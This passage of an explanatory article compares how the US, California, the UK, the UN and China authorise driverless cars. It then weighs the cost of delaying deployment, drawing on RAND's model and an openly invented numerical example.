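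| UN regulation, draft of January 2026 | Audit of the company's safety management, a safety case, and track and road tests | Monitoring and incident reports | At least as safe as a competent and careful human driver |
| China | Closed-course tests and supervised road tests, then pilots in approved areas | Data reports; authorities can suspend a pilot | Traffic law and set tests |

NHTSA has no general power to approve driving software before use. It has encouraged companies to publish voluntary safety assessments, but Covington notes that it doesn't approve or comment on them. Its main power comes later, when a safety defect appears. Federal law requires a recall even if the company has already fixed the fault. Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles in 2025 over collisions with chains and gates, months after it had updated them all, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless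 vehicles over minor crashes*. The number of recalls is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a fleet is today, but recall filings are useful evidence of how its vehicles fail.

California requires quarterly mileage reports, which fill part of the gap in federal crash data, but its rules don't cover fleets that operate only outside the state.

Before authorising a self-driving vehicle, the UK government will have to decide that the vehicle can drive "safely" and "legally" with nobody watching over it. Under the Automated Vehicles Act, "safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. An authorised company will be responsible for how the vehicle drives. The government planned to allow small pilot schemes carrying passengers from spring 2026, before the full system starts.

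A UN working party agreed the text of a regulation on automated driving in January 2026 and sent it to its parent body for a vote in June. Countries that apply such regulations generally accept one another's vehicle approvals, but each still decides where cars may drive. The draft is much broader than Regulation 157, which covers motorway lane-keeping and specifies responses to particular events, such as another car cutting in.

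China combines national rules with decisions by individual cities. Companies move from supervised tests to limited pilots in areas the cities choose. A 2023 transport ministry guideline allows fully automated taxis to use remote safety staff, but requires at least one for every three cars. Waymo had about one remote helper on duty for every 43 cars in February 2026. The jobs may differ, since Waymo's helpers don't watch the cars continuously, but the Chinese ratio provides far more human attention per car.

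None of these systems requires a car to reason. They assess results, the company's safety processes and the car's behaviour in specified situations. California requires companies to address "artificial intelligence safety", but a planner that follows fixed rules could meet that requirement as well as one that generates written reasoning.

The UK and UN standards come closest to requiring the kind of judgement that critics want, because they compare the car with a careful human driver, who can respond sensibly to a situation that no test included. If officials compare only average crash rates, a car could pass while handling rare events badly. Adding unannounced tests with altered scenes would let them check for this judgement without specifying how the software works.

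Some of California's rules reduce the need for such judgement. Emergency officials can send a company an electronic message marking an area to avoid, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. Since July 2026, companies have also had to certify that staff will answer an emergency phone line within 30 seconds; during the San Francisco blackout, a dispatcher waited 53 minutes. These are good precautions for a large fire, where someone has time to mark the area, but they would do little when an officer has just stepped into the road.

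### The cost of waiting

If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, refusing them permission will also lead to deaths in crashes they would have prevented. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared introducing automated cars when they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

Their model estimates yearly deaths from the number of miles people travel, the share of those miles that automated cars drive, and the death rates of both kinds of driver. In simplified form,

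lives saved in a year = D × s × r

where *D* is the number of deaths with only human drivers, *s* is the automated share of miles, and *r* is the reduction in the death rate. Kalra and Groves varied how quickly the cars spread and improved, among other things, to produce hundreds of possible futures. Over about 15 years, the early policy saved more lives in nearly all of them. Over several decades it did so in every future they examined, and in some the difference exceeded half a million lives.

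An invented example shows how such a large difference can arise. Suppose human drivers would cause 40,000 deaths a year, and the automated share of miles grows by two percentage points a year from its introduction. Under the early policy, cars start out 10% safer than people and improve by eight points a year until they are 90% safer. Under the late policy, cars enter service in year 16, when they are already 90% safer.

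| Policy | Lives saved over 25 years |
|---|---|
| Start now, with cars improving through use | 220,000 |
| Start now, with cars only 10% safer until year 16, then 90% safer | 157,000 |
| Wait until year 16 | 40,000 |
| Start now, but a backlash stops service from year 6 to year 20 | 15,000 |

The second row shows that early introduction can save lives even if developers learn nothing from driving among the public. Most of the gain comes from having a large fleet ready when the cars become very safe. If the late fleet could immediately reach the size of the early one, waiting would result in only about 10,000 more deaths than in the second row. The result therefore depends heavily on assuming that a late start also delays expansion. That is realistic for factories and depots, but companies might expand faster with a mature product than with an early one.

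In the last row, service resumes in year 21 with a small fleet of cars that are 90% safer. In that case, introducing the cars early saves fewer lives than waiting. The RAND comparison doesn't include a backlash like this, so its result doesn't address the fear that a few shocking crashes could delay the technology for years.

California's experience offers some evidence on that risk. In October 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and the company later closed its robotaxi business. Waymo kept its permits and grew rapidly. People and regulators distinguished between the two companies, though a mass-casualty crash might change that. Baron reports that Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana thinks society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi if companies were open about safety. Cruise's case, in which the company gave incomplete reports,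 suggests that concealment at least worsens the loss of trust.

Driverless cars can also save lives overall while increasing the risk to some people. A fleet that was 10% safer on average could protect its passengers much better but kill more pedestrians. Regulators could refuse permission unless the cars were at least as safe as human drivers for pedestrians and cyclists too. Waymo's record on city streets meets that test for pedestrian injuries. On freeways, the people most exposed to its recent mistakes were road workers, who don't benefit from a passenger's faster trip.

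It is harder to establish whether early use speeds improvement. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports a Times analysis that found Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, but that doesn't show that driving without a human at the wheel caused the improvement. Real traffic did expose the problem with closed lanes, but specialists at the wheel could have found it too and stopped the car at the cones. However, supervised driving costs more, covers fewer miles and reveals less about what the car does when nobody can take over.

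The case against waiting for cars that can reason is strongest on city streets like those where Waymo already operates. Its cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes there than the human benchmark. That is better than RAND's 75% threshold, although RAND counted deaths. Requiring the cars to reason like people before they could continue driving would probably mean more injuries in the meantime. Waymo has published no comparison with human drivers for freeways, so nobody can yet say whether keeping its cars off them leads to more deaths or fewer.
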